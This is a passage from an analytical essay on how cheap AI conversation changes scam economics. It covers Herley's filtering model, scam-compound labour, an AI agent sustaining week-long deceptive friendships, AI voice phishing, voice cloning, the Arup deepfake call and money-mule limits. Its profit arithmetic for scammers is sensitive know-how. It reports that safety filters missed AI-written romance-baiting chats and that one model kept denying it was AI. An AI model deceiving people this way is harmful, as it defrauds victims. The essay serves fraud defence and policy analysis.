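| Share of viable targets pursued | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of other people pursued | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Victims, as a share of the population | 8.18% | 0.34% |
| People pursued, as a share of the population | 24.6% | 1.63% |
| Profit per person in the population | 57 cents | 1.8 cents |

When the density of viable targets falls tenfold, the number of victims falls 24-fold. At the lower density, two thirds of the viable targets escape. Each would have earned the scammer nine times the cost of a failure, but finding them would mean talking to too many people who would never pay.

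### An absurd opening as a filter

Herley found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Nigeria was so closely linked to fraud that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed in the country's name. A scammer could just as easily claim to be in Portugal or New Jersey. Herley doubts that stupidity explains the choice, because the rest of the scam takes inventiveness and skill at manipulation.

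In Herley's explanation, most of the scammer's work comes after someone replies. Sending the email costs almost nothing per person, but a reply leads to a long exchange of emails and sometimes phone calls. The scammer therefore wants replies only from people who are likely to pay. Someone who believes the story for a while but backs out when asked for money is a false positive who takes up the scammer's time.

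An absurd opening drives many of these people away before the scammer spends any time on them. Anyone who has seen such an email before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative will ignore it, and the few who still reply are unusually trusting. Herley accepts that a more believable email would get more replies, including some from additional people who would pay. But it would also attract so many people who wouldn't pay that the scammer's profit would fall.

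Expensive conversations also make a scam risky for anyone with a small budget. Suppose each conversation costs $20, one in 1,000 succeeds and the scammer has $10,000. The money runs out after 500 conversations, with about a 60% chance that none has succeeded. Herley concludes that such a scammer has to be even choosier than the most profitable strategy would suggest.

### When talking becomes cheap

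Suppose a successful scam earns $2,000, and each failed conversation costs $20 of a worker's time. Talking to everyone who replies is profitable only if more than 20/2,020 of them, or about 1 in 100, end up paying. If an AI cuts that cost to $0.20, the break-even rate falls to 0.20/2,000.20, or about 1 in 10,000.

The same $10,000 now buys 50,000 conversations instead of 500. If one in 1,000 still succeeds, the scammer can expect about 50 victims and is almost certain to find at least one.

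These costs are invented, but 20 cents is not too low for a short exchange. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) ran 1,200 simulated scam conversations between AI models for $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted this change in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They thought that scams are limited by the labour of persuading people who have already replied, and that LLMs remove this limit. One scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, day and night, in any language. Schneier and Raghavan therefore thought that testing whether ChatGPT's phishing emails got more clicks missed the main risk.

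They also argued that LLMs' tendency to confidently make things up, a flaw in most uses, would help a scammer respond to whatever a target said. They expected the pool of victims to grow, because far more people will believe a subtle, flexible scammer than a Nigerian prince.

An older field study fits their claim about labour. In *Scambaiter*, Park, Jones and colleagues describe advertising goods on Craigslist for three months in 2013 at more than the price of a new item, so that only scammers would be interested. They received 13,215 opening messages from scammers, many automated, and their software replied to 8,048. Scammers continued only 1,626 of these conversations, about one in five. The scammers may not have had enough workers to answer the rest, but some may have spotted the decoy or abandoned the email account.

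It is harder to tell whether LLMs have since removed this limit. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed still found trafficked workers cheaper than LLMs for the long conversations of romance-baiting. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams using Reddit data, does not estimate how many messages LLMs wrote, because the researchers couldn't distinguish LLM-written messages from human ones.

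Cheaper conversation has a limited effect on the number of victims if nothing else changes. In Herley's case where 1 person in 100 is viable, cutting the cost of conversation, C, to a hundredth raises the share of viable targets caught by the most profitable strategy from 34% to about 98%, given the same ability to score people. The number of victims roughly triples, but it can't rise much further because few people who would pay are left.

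The effect is larger when different people fall for different scams. Herley supposes that the viable targets in the same case belong to 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different scam. The best strategy then catches only 1.96% of them, because each group is too small to be worth searching for. Cutting C to a twentieth of its value would almost exactly cancel this protection.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) similarly predict that cyberattackers will tailor attacks to individual users instead of using whatever works against the most users. Some of the attacks the researchers tested were still too expensive to use widely, but they expect the incentive to grow as LLMs get cheaper.

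### Why a believable opening then pays better

A crude opening makes sense only if avoiding wasted conversations saves the scammer more money than losing victims costs. In an invented example, a scammer can send one of two emails to the same million people. The crude one gets 200 replies and 10 paying victims, while the believable one gets 20,000 replies and 40 paying victims. Each victim is again worth $2,000.

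| Opening | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per failed conversation | Profit at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 200 | 10 | $16,200 | $19,962 |
| Believable | 20,000 | 40 | −$319,200 | $76,008 |

When a failed conversation costs $20, the believable email costs the scammer far more than it brings in. At 20 cents, it earns almost four times as much as the crude one. The believable email brings in 30 more victims, worth $60,000, but also 19,770 more failed conversations, so it earns more than the crude one whenever a failed conversation costs less than about $3.

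The break-even density depends on the ratio of C to G, so a larger prize has the same effect as cheaper labour. A scammer who expects to take $50,000 from each victim can spend $500 on every failed conversation and still break even at a density of about 1%. This may be why romance-baiting scammers could use friendly, believable openings long before LLMs, even though romance-baiting takes so much work.

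Cheap conversation therefore lets even a weak persuader make money. If the AI in the example persuaded only a quarter as many people, the believable email would still bring in 10 victims and about $16,000, nearly as much as the crude email earned with human labour. But the scammer also has much less reason to keep the opening email crude, because any improvement that brings in more victims is now worth making, even if it also attracts thousands of people who never pay.

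This assumes that a believable opening brings in more victims. Jakobsson and Yen (2015), in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, tested part of this assumption by asking 107 people to identify the main risk in each of eight messages. For the four targeted scams, between 42% and 63% of answers missed the danger. For one traditional Nigerian scam, only 6% did, according to Jakobsson (2015), in slides of the same title. Missing the danger in a survey is very different from sending money, but the gap between the two kinds of scam is large. It is also consistent with the phishing tests by Heiding and colleagues, where ordinary scam emails did much worse than AI-written ones.

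Replies may also help later messages reach the inbox. Jakobsson and Yen sent old scam emails to three Gmail accounts set up to reply automatically with a short thank-you. The automatic reply worked on only one account, where 90% of the scam emails reached the inbox, compared with 2% on the other two. The researchers concluded that Gmail relied heavily on the sender's reputation, which replies improve. If so, a crude email that few people answer is less likely to reach the inbox. They tested only three accounts, though, and filters have changed since 2015.

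### Whether scammers were crude on purpose

Herley had no data on how often different kinds of email succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a blog post about Herley's paper, calls this perhaps the paper's weakest point. Herley's count shows which stories scammers send most often, but not which make the most money. Beginners might be sending huge numbers of Nigerian stories that hardly ever work, while a few believable emails earn most of the profit.

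The break-even condition still holds despite this criticism, because it follows from the definitions of gain and cost. The claim that crude emails earned more than believable ones is empirical, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Some evidence suggests that scammers try to avoid wasted conversations. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a study that used an LLM to pose as a victim, describes a codeword that Nigerian scammers send early in a conversation to find out whether they are talking to another scammer. In *Send to which account?* (2025), a test of a similar system, conversations with scammers lasted an average of 12.2 turns over 10.9 days, and the decoy was never going to pay. This shows that false positives waste a lot of time, but it doesn't show that scammers write absurd emails to avoid them.

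Scammers may write badly because they can't do better. The blog post calls the Nigerian story "the weapon of the weak scammer", who sends it out and hopes for one exceptionally gullible reader. It also suggests that newcomers copied friends and relatives who had succeeded with the same story. Setting the story in Nigeria also makes it easier to support with local documents, officials and accomplices, which matters because some victims travel there to check that the deal is real.

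Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson (2019), in *The gift of the gab*, found evidence for this view. In 2014, they answered fake adverts for flats in British cities and had 44 email conversations with what they think were about 21 scammers. In 98% of the conversations, the scammer made more than one spelling or grammar mistake. One scammer sent the same email three times, and others signed with the wrong name or addressed the wrong person. In a quarter of the conversations, the scammer never made clear how to pay or how much.

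A deliberate filter should work at the start, when it can save the most effort. Mistakes late in a conversation put off people the scammer has already spent time on, so such mistakes look more like a lack of skill. However, a rental scam starts with an attractive flat at a low price, which isn't absurd, so the study can't establish why other scammers chose the Nigerian story.

These scammers also relied heavily on copied scripts. Scripts make conversation cheaper but lower its quality. Only 39% of the emails answered all of the supposed tenant's questions. An LLM can write a new answer to every question for very little money, so scammers no longer have to send less relevant replies to keep costs down.

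The blog post proposes testing Herley's theory by finding out where the senders really are. If many people outside Nigeria pretended to be there, that would suggest they wanted the effect the name has on readers. Park and colleagues traced scammers, and 50.3% of the internet addresses they found were in Nigeria. But these scammers posed as ordinary buyers and didn't open with a Nigerian story. The result shows that people in Nigeria could run a scam without that story, which is some evidence against the idea that they had no alternative. It doesn't show where the people who do tell the story live.

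Which explanation is right matters less for the effect of AI, because both predict fewer crude openings. If scammers were crude on purpose, cheap conversation removes most of their reason to be, and if they lacked skill, an LLM can supply it. But the explanations differ on timing. Scammers who filter on purpose would improve their openings only after conversation became cheap, while unskilled ones would do so as soon as they could get help with writing.

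Some scammers had moved away from crude openings well before LLMs. Jakobsson and Yen accepted that driving away sceptical readers probably still worked for some frauds in 2015, but thought more realistic scams were replacing that approach. Van Der Zee and colleagues likewise point out that advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays up front for something that never arrives, no longer depends on stories that only exceptionally gullible people would believe.

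### Costs that remain when talk is free

Even if conversation were free, a target who never pays could still cost the scammer money. To collect money, the scammer has to give the target a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet to send it to. The account often belongs to a "mule", someone criminals have recruited to receive stolen money. A target who reports the account instead of paying can get it closed.

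*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models scammers who face AI decoys that pose as victims to learn the details of the scammers' mule accounts. In the baseline version, 22.9% of conversations with decoys expose an account. The scammer starts with 50 accounts, which would last for about 220 such conversations. A real gang can recruit more mules, but more conversations would use up accounts faster.

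In the same model, the scammer's average profit turns negative when somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts are decoys. Each turn with a decoy costs the scammer a twentieth of a payment's value, so this threshold depends partly on the cost of talking. If conversation became almost free, a larger share of decoys would probably be needed to make scamming unprofitable. Decoys that only waste a scammer's time, a tactic Herley recommended in 2012, would lose most of their effect.

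The payment stage can also make a crude opening the better choice again. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who never pay learns an account number and reports it, and that each lost account costs the scammer $500. This adds an average of $5 to the cost of each failed conversation, which raises C from $0.20 to $5.20 and the break-even density from 0.01% to about 0.26%. In the example with two emails, the believable one now loses about $24,000, while the crude one still earns about $19,000.

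However, when conversation is cheap, the scammer can ask more questions and wait longer before revealing anything valuable, such as an account number. This can do the filtering that the absurd opening used to do. If it cut the share of failed conversations in which the scammer loses an account from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the believable email would earn about $66,000. Screening people this way takes its own skill, because the AI has to tell a hesitant victim from a decoy without scaring the victim off.

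## Deception sustained over weeks, or by voice and video

A long fraud takes several skills that a phishing email doesn't, including telling a hesitant victim from a decoy. In romance-baiting, whoever plays the character has to keep the character's job, family and history consistent and remember what the victim said three weeks ago. They also have to notice when the victim is lonely or suspicious, and have a good answer when the victim asks why they can never meet. Other costly frauds depend on impersonating someone the victim already knows, such as a grandson or a finance director, whose voice or face the victim can compare with memory.

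Small weaknesses matter more in a long fraud. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that the character makes a mistake bad enough to end the relationship. The chance of getting through 60 days is 0.98^60, or about 30%. Cutting the daily risk to 0.5% raises that chance to about 74%. A criminal who emails a thousand people may need only one attempt to work, but romance-baiting requires avoiding such a mistake with the same person every day. A model that writes excellent single messages could still fail at this if it contradicts itself every few weeks.

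### The work inside a scam compound

Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 show who supplies these skills today. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe. The sample therefore probably leans towards people who had already got out, who may not know about the newest methods.

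The workers who chat with victims need less personal talent than one might expect. Recruits get training, a detailed playbook and scripts, and one described much of the job as copying and pasting. Other teams provide supporting material, such as a beach photo when the character claims to be on holiday. Much of the skill is therefore in the organisation's training, scripts and support teams, which makes it easier to hand over to software.

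In the Myanmar division described earlier, 87% of the staff did this scripted work. The share may differ elsewhere, but the split between chatting and taking the money seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described one group handing victims over to the other.

All 34 insiders who discussed AI with the researchers used ChatGPT as their everyday tool. Managers feared government surveillance and told them to avoid Chinese models. One worker who spoke no English relied on ChatGPT for everything in English. But fewer than 35% described any of the more ambitious uses, such as parallel chats, and none described full automation.

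The insiders all said that senior specialists handle the final stage, in which the victim sends large sums. This stage is short, but a mistake in it can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to improvise, read the victim's emotions and respond to resistance. If a victim has $100,000 to lose and a skilled person is ten percentage points more likely to get it than an AI, using the person brings in an average of $10,000 more per victim. That is far more than an AI would save in wages, so criminals have good reason to automate this stage last.

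### What a human scammer costs

The insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Greenberg (2026) explains in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that many compounds pay them nothing, or so little that they stay in debt. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air." Some compounds also make money by selling workers their freedom, and one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

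Evidence from outside the interviews is consistent with this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to write to victims and manage its staff. The network's users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

However, the price of AI-written text alone can't easily explain why criminals still prefer people. Suppose a compound spends $300 a month on food, lodging and guards for a worker who keeps 30 chats going, or $10 per chat. Squire's short simulated scam conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, so one a day would cost 45 cents a month. Real chats are longer, and a model has to reread notes on earlier ones, but even at ten times the price, the AI would cost less than half as much as the worker.

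The insiders may have been comparing workers with the higher model prices of 2024 and 2025, or including the cost of building a reliable system. Compounds also have a reason to keep workers because they can demand ransoms for them. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, suggested to Greenberg that the syndicates may not yet "feel forced to automate." If so, cheap labour is a weak barrier to automation. Police raids could push criminals towards AI by making compounds harder to run. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam group, pointed out to Greenberg that an automated operation could fit in a two-bedroom apartment.

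### A week of texting with an AI

Gressel and colleagues ran a trial in early 2025 to find out whether an AI could do the chatting by itself. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants didn't know that either partner was an AI.

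Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The agent's software summarised each day's chat for later reference, restarted conversations that had gone quiet and timed replies more like a person would. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

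The AI did better on almost every measure. The 22 people who finished gave it an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the human partner, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. When it asked them to install the app, 46% agreed, compared with 18% for the human.

The agent forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again, but participants accepted ordinary excuses about being forgetful. Errors that seem likely to expose an AI may therefore rarely end a friendly conversation, which would make it easier to keep the daily risk of detection low.

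Only one participant realized without being told that a partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as when fraud victims see the warning signs only afterwards. It could also mean that the signs were clear enough for anyone with a reason to look. In that case, a warning from a bank or relative partway through a scam might help more than this trial suggests.

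The difference in app installations is less certain than the difference in trust. The percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people out of 22. Because each person got both requests, the comparison depends on those who agreed to only one. If all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, six agreed only to the AI's and nobody agreed only to the human's. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four turned the AI down, that chance rises to 7%, above the 5% that researchers usually accept.

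The requests also differed, so that participants wouldn't become suspicious. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app it claimed to have made. Many people would try an app as a favour to a new friend, whatever they thought of the friend's conversation. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

The human partner had only six hours of training, which is too little to make someone the expert in romance scams that Greenberg's article describes. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers would probably do better than their staff did, because real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. Participants had agreed to keep chatting, so the trial also skipped the first days of a real scam, when most targets stop answering. On the other hand, university volunteers may know more about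 online deception than typical victims do.

Despite its headline figures, the trial therefore supports only the claim that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week and win at least as much trust as people with brief training. It has not yet been tested over three months or compared with experienced scammers.

Newer models may be better at this, but they may also refuse more often. Anthropic told Greenberg that it now tests for romance scams before every launch, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request to invest, while the weeks of friendly chat contain little that would look wrong. In their own test, filters from Google, Meta and OpenAI correctly identified none of 250 AI-written romance-baiting dialogues. In their 2026 retests, ChatGPT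 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AI when the other person objected that the deception was unethical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

### Phone calls by AI

A phone call leaves an AI much less time to think than a text conversation. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested whether AI could manage phishing by voice, or "vishing", in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). They combined OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with commercial speech software and had it call 240 people playing a secretary at an invented company. Each person took three calls, and in one of them the AI tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

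Overall, 52% gave the information away. The figure was 77% among people who had only been asked to act professionally, and 33% among those who had heard that criminals had already tricked the company by phone. Of the 116 people who didn't give the information, 48 stalled, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague, and the AI then tended to hang up. A skilled human caller might have kept some of them talking.

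The voice wasn't very convincing. In a quarter of the calls, the AI took more than 2.1 seconds on average to reply. After learning that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had recognised this at once or after a few exchanges, though hindsight may have raised the number. Even if the real figure was much lower, some people must have given a password to a caller they believed was a machine. Many legitimate companies use automated callers, so a plausible reason for the call may matter more than sounding human.

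These calls cost an average of $0.39 each, and each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the secretaries. The secretaries were protecting invented secrets and had nothing to lose, so the success rates probably don't carry over to real offices. The test also had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI did as well as a person.

Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human voices in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% for calls from a supposed relative in distress. Participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed.

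The same study estimated that a scammer paying a human caller American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, a criminal would need between 226 and 655 days of nonstop calls to recover the cost of building the system. The comparison with American wages is of little use for judging scam compounds that hardly pay their workers. An AI voice can deliver a prepared pitch as well as a person, but because participants only listened or read, this experiment couldn't test whether it can answer an awkward question.

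The best evidence about live persuasion with real money at stake comes from debt collection. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay. Much of the gap closed when human callers replaced the AI six days after the missed payment. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the late amount than those called only by humans.

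Debt collection differs from fraud because the borrower owes the money and the lender doesn't need to hide who is calling. The paper also dates from March 2025, so its AI callers are older than today's voice systems. Still, its findings are a reason not to assume that an AI people like and trust can also get them to pay.

### Recognising a cloned voice

A caller who uses a cloned voice can exploit the listener's trust in the person being imitated. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes how cloning software measures features of a short recording, such as tone, accent and rhythm, and applies them to new words. A listener might still detect the clone by noticing that it doesn't sound like the right person or doesn't sound human.

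Listeners are bad at telling a cloned voice from the real speaker's and at recognizing AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) includes 2025 experiments by Barrington and colleagues, in which people matched a clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

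The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people recognise a real voice. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, supply that comparison, using 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 public figures:

| Second recording | Judged to be the same speaker |
|---|---|
| Same person, another real recording | 69% |
| Clone of the same person | 59% |
| Different person of similar age and accent, same gender | 26% |

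The clones got about three quarters of the way from a stranger's voice to the real one. They fell short mainly because listeners often fail to match even two genuine recordings. In 78% of judgments, though, the listener hadn't correctly named the speaker. A mother is far more familiar with her son's voice, which should help her detect a clone, but she may be frightened and listening over a poor line. None of these experiments tested people on their own relatives' voices.

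People's accuracy at detecting AI-generated voices varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies find between 60% and 80% accuracy, though one found 42%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a pooled estimate of 62%, based on only eight results.

Scam scripts don't seem to make AI voices easier to recognize. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of scam calls, half in generic AI voices and half read by people, and classified only 37.5% correctly. They took pauses and filler words as signs of a human, but the AI clips had these too. They also mistook the human recordings for AI most of the time, which suggests that they were suspicious but couldn't tell which calls were AI. The study used only two AI voices and two human readers, so the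 results might reflect those particular voices.

Even 60% accuracy would be of little use in daily life. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and a listener correctly identifies 60% of cloned voices and 60% of real ones. In 100,000 calls, the listener would suspect 60 of the 100 clones but also nearly 40,000 genuine callers. Only about one suspicion in 670 would be right, so people would soon learn to ignore their doubts.

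### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

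This deception took about 22,000 times the average loss reported in phishing complaints to the FBI. The employee had doubted the message after spotting its warning sign, but seeing familiar faces overcame that doubt.

The criminals may have needed little conversational skill for the video meeting. Hong Kong police believed they had made the fakes in advance from existing footage and added AI-generated voices. By the police account, the figures on screen asked the employee for an introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. The criminals then continued by message, email and one-to-one video call. They also had to invent a reason for secrecy and find an employee who could send such sums, which are old fraud skills that don't need AI.

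One case can't show how often this works. Criminals might have tried the same thing on hundreds of firms, and failed attempts rarely make the news. If every success were as large as this one, a success rate of one in 500 would still bring in an average of $50,000 per attempt.

Romance-baiting operations use fake video more routinely. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and at least three quarters described synthetic faces or voices. Their accounts included short video calls in which software swaps the worker's face to reassure a doubtful victim. One all-male team posing as soldiers shared a face-swapping laptop so that several workers could play the same character. The software changes only the worker's appearance in these calls, and a person still does the talking.

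### Where AI can replace the scammer

Records of real scams show AI taking on more of the conversation with targets. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT mostly to translate chats. The group had many false starts, and some targets told the scammers to leave them alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, in which an AI chatbot posed as a receptionist and sent targets on to Telegram. There, both staff and software chatted with them, and a human "mentor" used ChatGPT to press for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but based that estimate mainly on what the scammers themselves had typed.

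The mentor's role matches what the compound insiders described. Taken together, the experiments and these cases put AI at very different levels in different parts of a fraud:

| Task | AI compared with people | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a first message | About equal to professionals | Whether victims then lose more |
| Friendly chat for a week | At least equal to people with brief training | Months of chat, and experienced scammers |
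| Delivering a phone pitch | Best voices about equal | Compliance when listeners have something to lose |
| Imitating a known voice | Close to a real recording in short clips | Relatives' voices in a live call |
| Persuading someone to pay by phone | Worse, in debt collection before March 2025 | Current systems, and fraud |
| Talking live on video as a known person | No comparison | Nearly everything |
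| Getting a victim to send large sums | No comparison | Nearly everything |

For romance-baiting, this weakens the premise that AI will make scams cheap to run at scale before it can deceive people skilfully. AI already handles the chats fairly well, and these take up most of the labour, so an automated scam wouldn't have to rely on poor conversation.

But the number of victims may not rise as fast as the number of chats. In the Myanmar division, about 260 people found and befriended victims, while about 40 did everything else, including taking the money. If AI brought in ten times as many trusting victims, those 40 couldn't handle them all, so the syndicate would have to train many more specialists, choose only the richest victims, or let the AI ask for the money.

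## What stops a deceived person's money from being lost

A criminal profits from deceiving someone only if the money leaves the victim's account and reaches a place where no bank can take it back. The argument's fifth premise assumes that criminals can do this, but some researchers consider it the hardest part of the crime. If they are right, an AI that deceives ten times as many people might add very little to total losses.

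### Plenty of passwords, few ways to use them

Florêncio and Herley made this case for American consumers' bank accounts in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). Under Regulation E, a US rule, a consumer is liable for at most $50 when a thief electronically transfers money from their account, and most banks refund the $50 too.

Florêncio and Herley infer that banks can usually reverse a transfer that needs only a password, because banks offer refunds to customers who report theft. If a thief with only a password could send money somewhere untraceable, with no way to reverse the payment, any customer could move their own savings to a hidden account, blame a thief and collect a refund, and banks couldn't afford to offer refunds.

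Thieves get round this by using mules. The thief moves money from the victim's account to the mule's, and the mule forwards it in a way that nobody can undo, for instance through a service that pays out cash. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief takes $9,000 and lets the mule keep 10%:

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
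| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The money mule, who often thinks moving the money is a real job, ends up paying for the theft. If the mule has no money left, one of the banks bears the loss.

Thieves soon use up their mules, because banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. The journalist Brian Krebs, who says he has interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most received only one transfer and were each worth slightly less than $10,000 to the thieves. The technology company Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule.

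Prices on criminal forums also suggest that access to an account is hard to turn into cash. Sellers typically asked for 5% of an account's balance or less, and nobody would sell access to $5,000 for $250 if they could easily take the $5,000. Florêncio and Herley caution that these were asking prices, and that they knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale.

Suppose a gang has 10,000 stolen logins and 100 money mules, each of whom can receive one transfer of $9,000. The gang can steal $900,000. If AI-written phishing brings it 100,000 logins, it can still steal only $900,000. Picking the richest accounts doesn't help much, because each mule can still receive only $9,000.

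However, recruiting mules usually takes deception too. The gangs that Florêncio and Herley describe recruited them with fake work-from-home jobs, and an LLM can write to job seekers as easily as to bank customers. The difficulty of deceiving people, in this case the mules, could therefore still limit these thefts.

An FBI case shows that one deceived mule can be worth about a hundred times what Krebs thought. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri tried to pay more than $1.3 million to what looked like a title company. The receiving account belonged to a scam victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

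According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), Krebs objected that the main victims of stolen banking logins were small and medium-sized businesses, which Regulation E doesn't protect. Florêncio and Herley had limited their argument to consumers, but they also made a rough estimate for small businesses. If 1% of the 1.25 million American firms with 10 to 1,000 employees each lost $10,000 a year, the total would be $125 million. Reported losses from business email compromise in 2025 were about 24 times that, probably in large part because criminals no longer need a firm's banking password if they can get an employee to make the payment.

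### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), found a similar bottleneck behind spam that sold medicines, fake watches and pirated software. They collected almost a billion links from spam over three months and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised.

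Levchenko and colleagues then compared how easily a spammer could replace each part of the business. A new web address could cost less than $1, and thousands of companies were willing to host a website. A new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept a spammer as a customer. The researchers concluded that pressure on banks would hurt spammers more than closing their websites.

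These sellers needed card payments because their customers were willing buyers, most of whom expected a parcel. The finding applies well to fake online shops, which also have to accept cards. It applies less to criminals who have a victim's banking password or have persuaded the victim to send cryptocurrency.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI model can't reliably refuse to help with phishing, because a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. The email becomes harmful when a criminal combines it with other steps, which the model doesn't see. They say the main defences should therefore be outside the model, such as email filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training.

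Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context is convincing, especially for romance-baiting, where commercial filters failed to recognise AI-written chats. Their proposed defences are less convincing for that crime, because a friendly chat on a messaging app may contain no malicious link for weeks, and staff training did little even against phishing. Their examples also leave out the payment itself, where banks have some of their best chances to stop a fraud.

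### From a visit to a fraudulent payment

Florêncio and Herley's view implies that most stolen passwords go to waste. Oest and colleagues found a 7.42% fraud rate among visitors to phishing pages in 2018 and 2019, which suggests much less waste. If criminals could use only one login in 10,000, the rate would be far below 1%. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because the study counts a fraudulent transaction even if the company later reversed it. But criminals clearly got at least as far as trying to move the money.

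The same study shows how little time defenders have to block a page. On average, a phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security organisations detected it after almost nine hours, by which time 63% of the victims had already visited. Browser warnings then worked quickly:

| Time after detection | How well the attack still worked, compared with just before |
|---|---|
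| 1 hour | 72% |
| 2 hours | 44% |
| 7 hours or more | 0–10% |

Most of the harm therefore came from slow detection, and faster detection would have prevented more of it than better warnings would. A few attacks were also far more successful than the averages suggest. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and one campaign lasted almost nine months. Many phishing pages show harmless content to the automated systems that look for them, which helps them stay online.

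A company can still protect an account after a customer has entered the password on a phishing site. Fraud follows the visit by five days on average, so a company that notices the visit can often lock the account in time. The researchers' own system helped protect tens of thousands of accounts this way.

Closing phishing sites sooner should also reduce the number of stolen passwords. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore estimates that worldwide cooperation would halve both the time the sites stay up and the number of bank accounts criminals get into. If Florêncio and Herley are right, though, losses would fall by much less than half, because criminals would still have more logins than they could use.

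More recent evidence comes from Darcula, a network that sent phishing texts in about 130 countries. According to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*, people clicked on its links 13 million times in seven months, and 884,000 entered their card details. That is about 7% of clicks, or half the share of visits that led to submitted details in Bursztein and colleagues' study. The pages and the information they asked for were different, so the lower rate doesn't show that people have become more careful.

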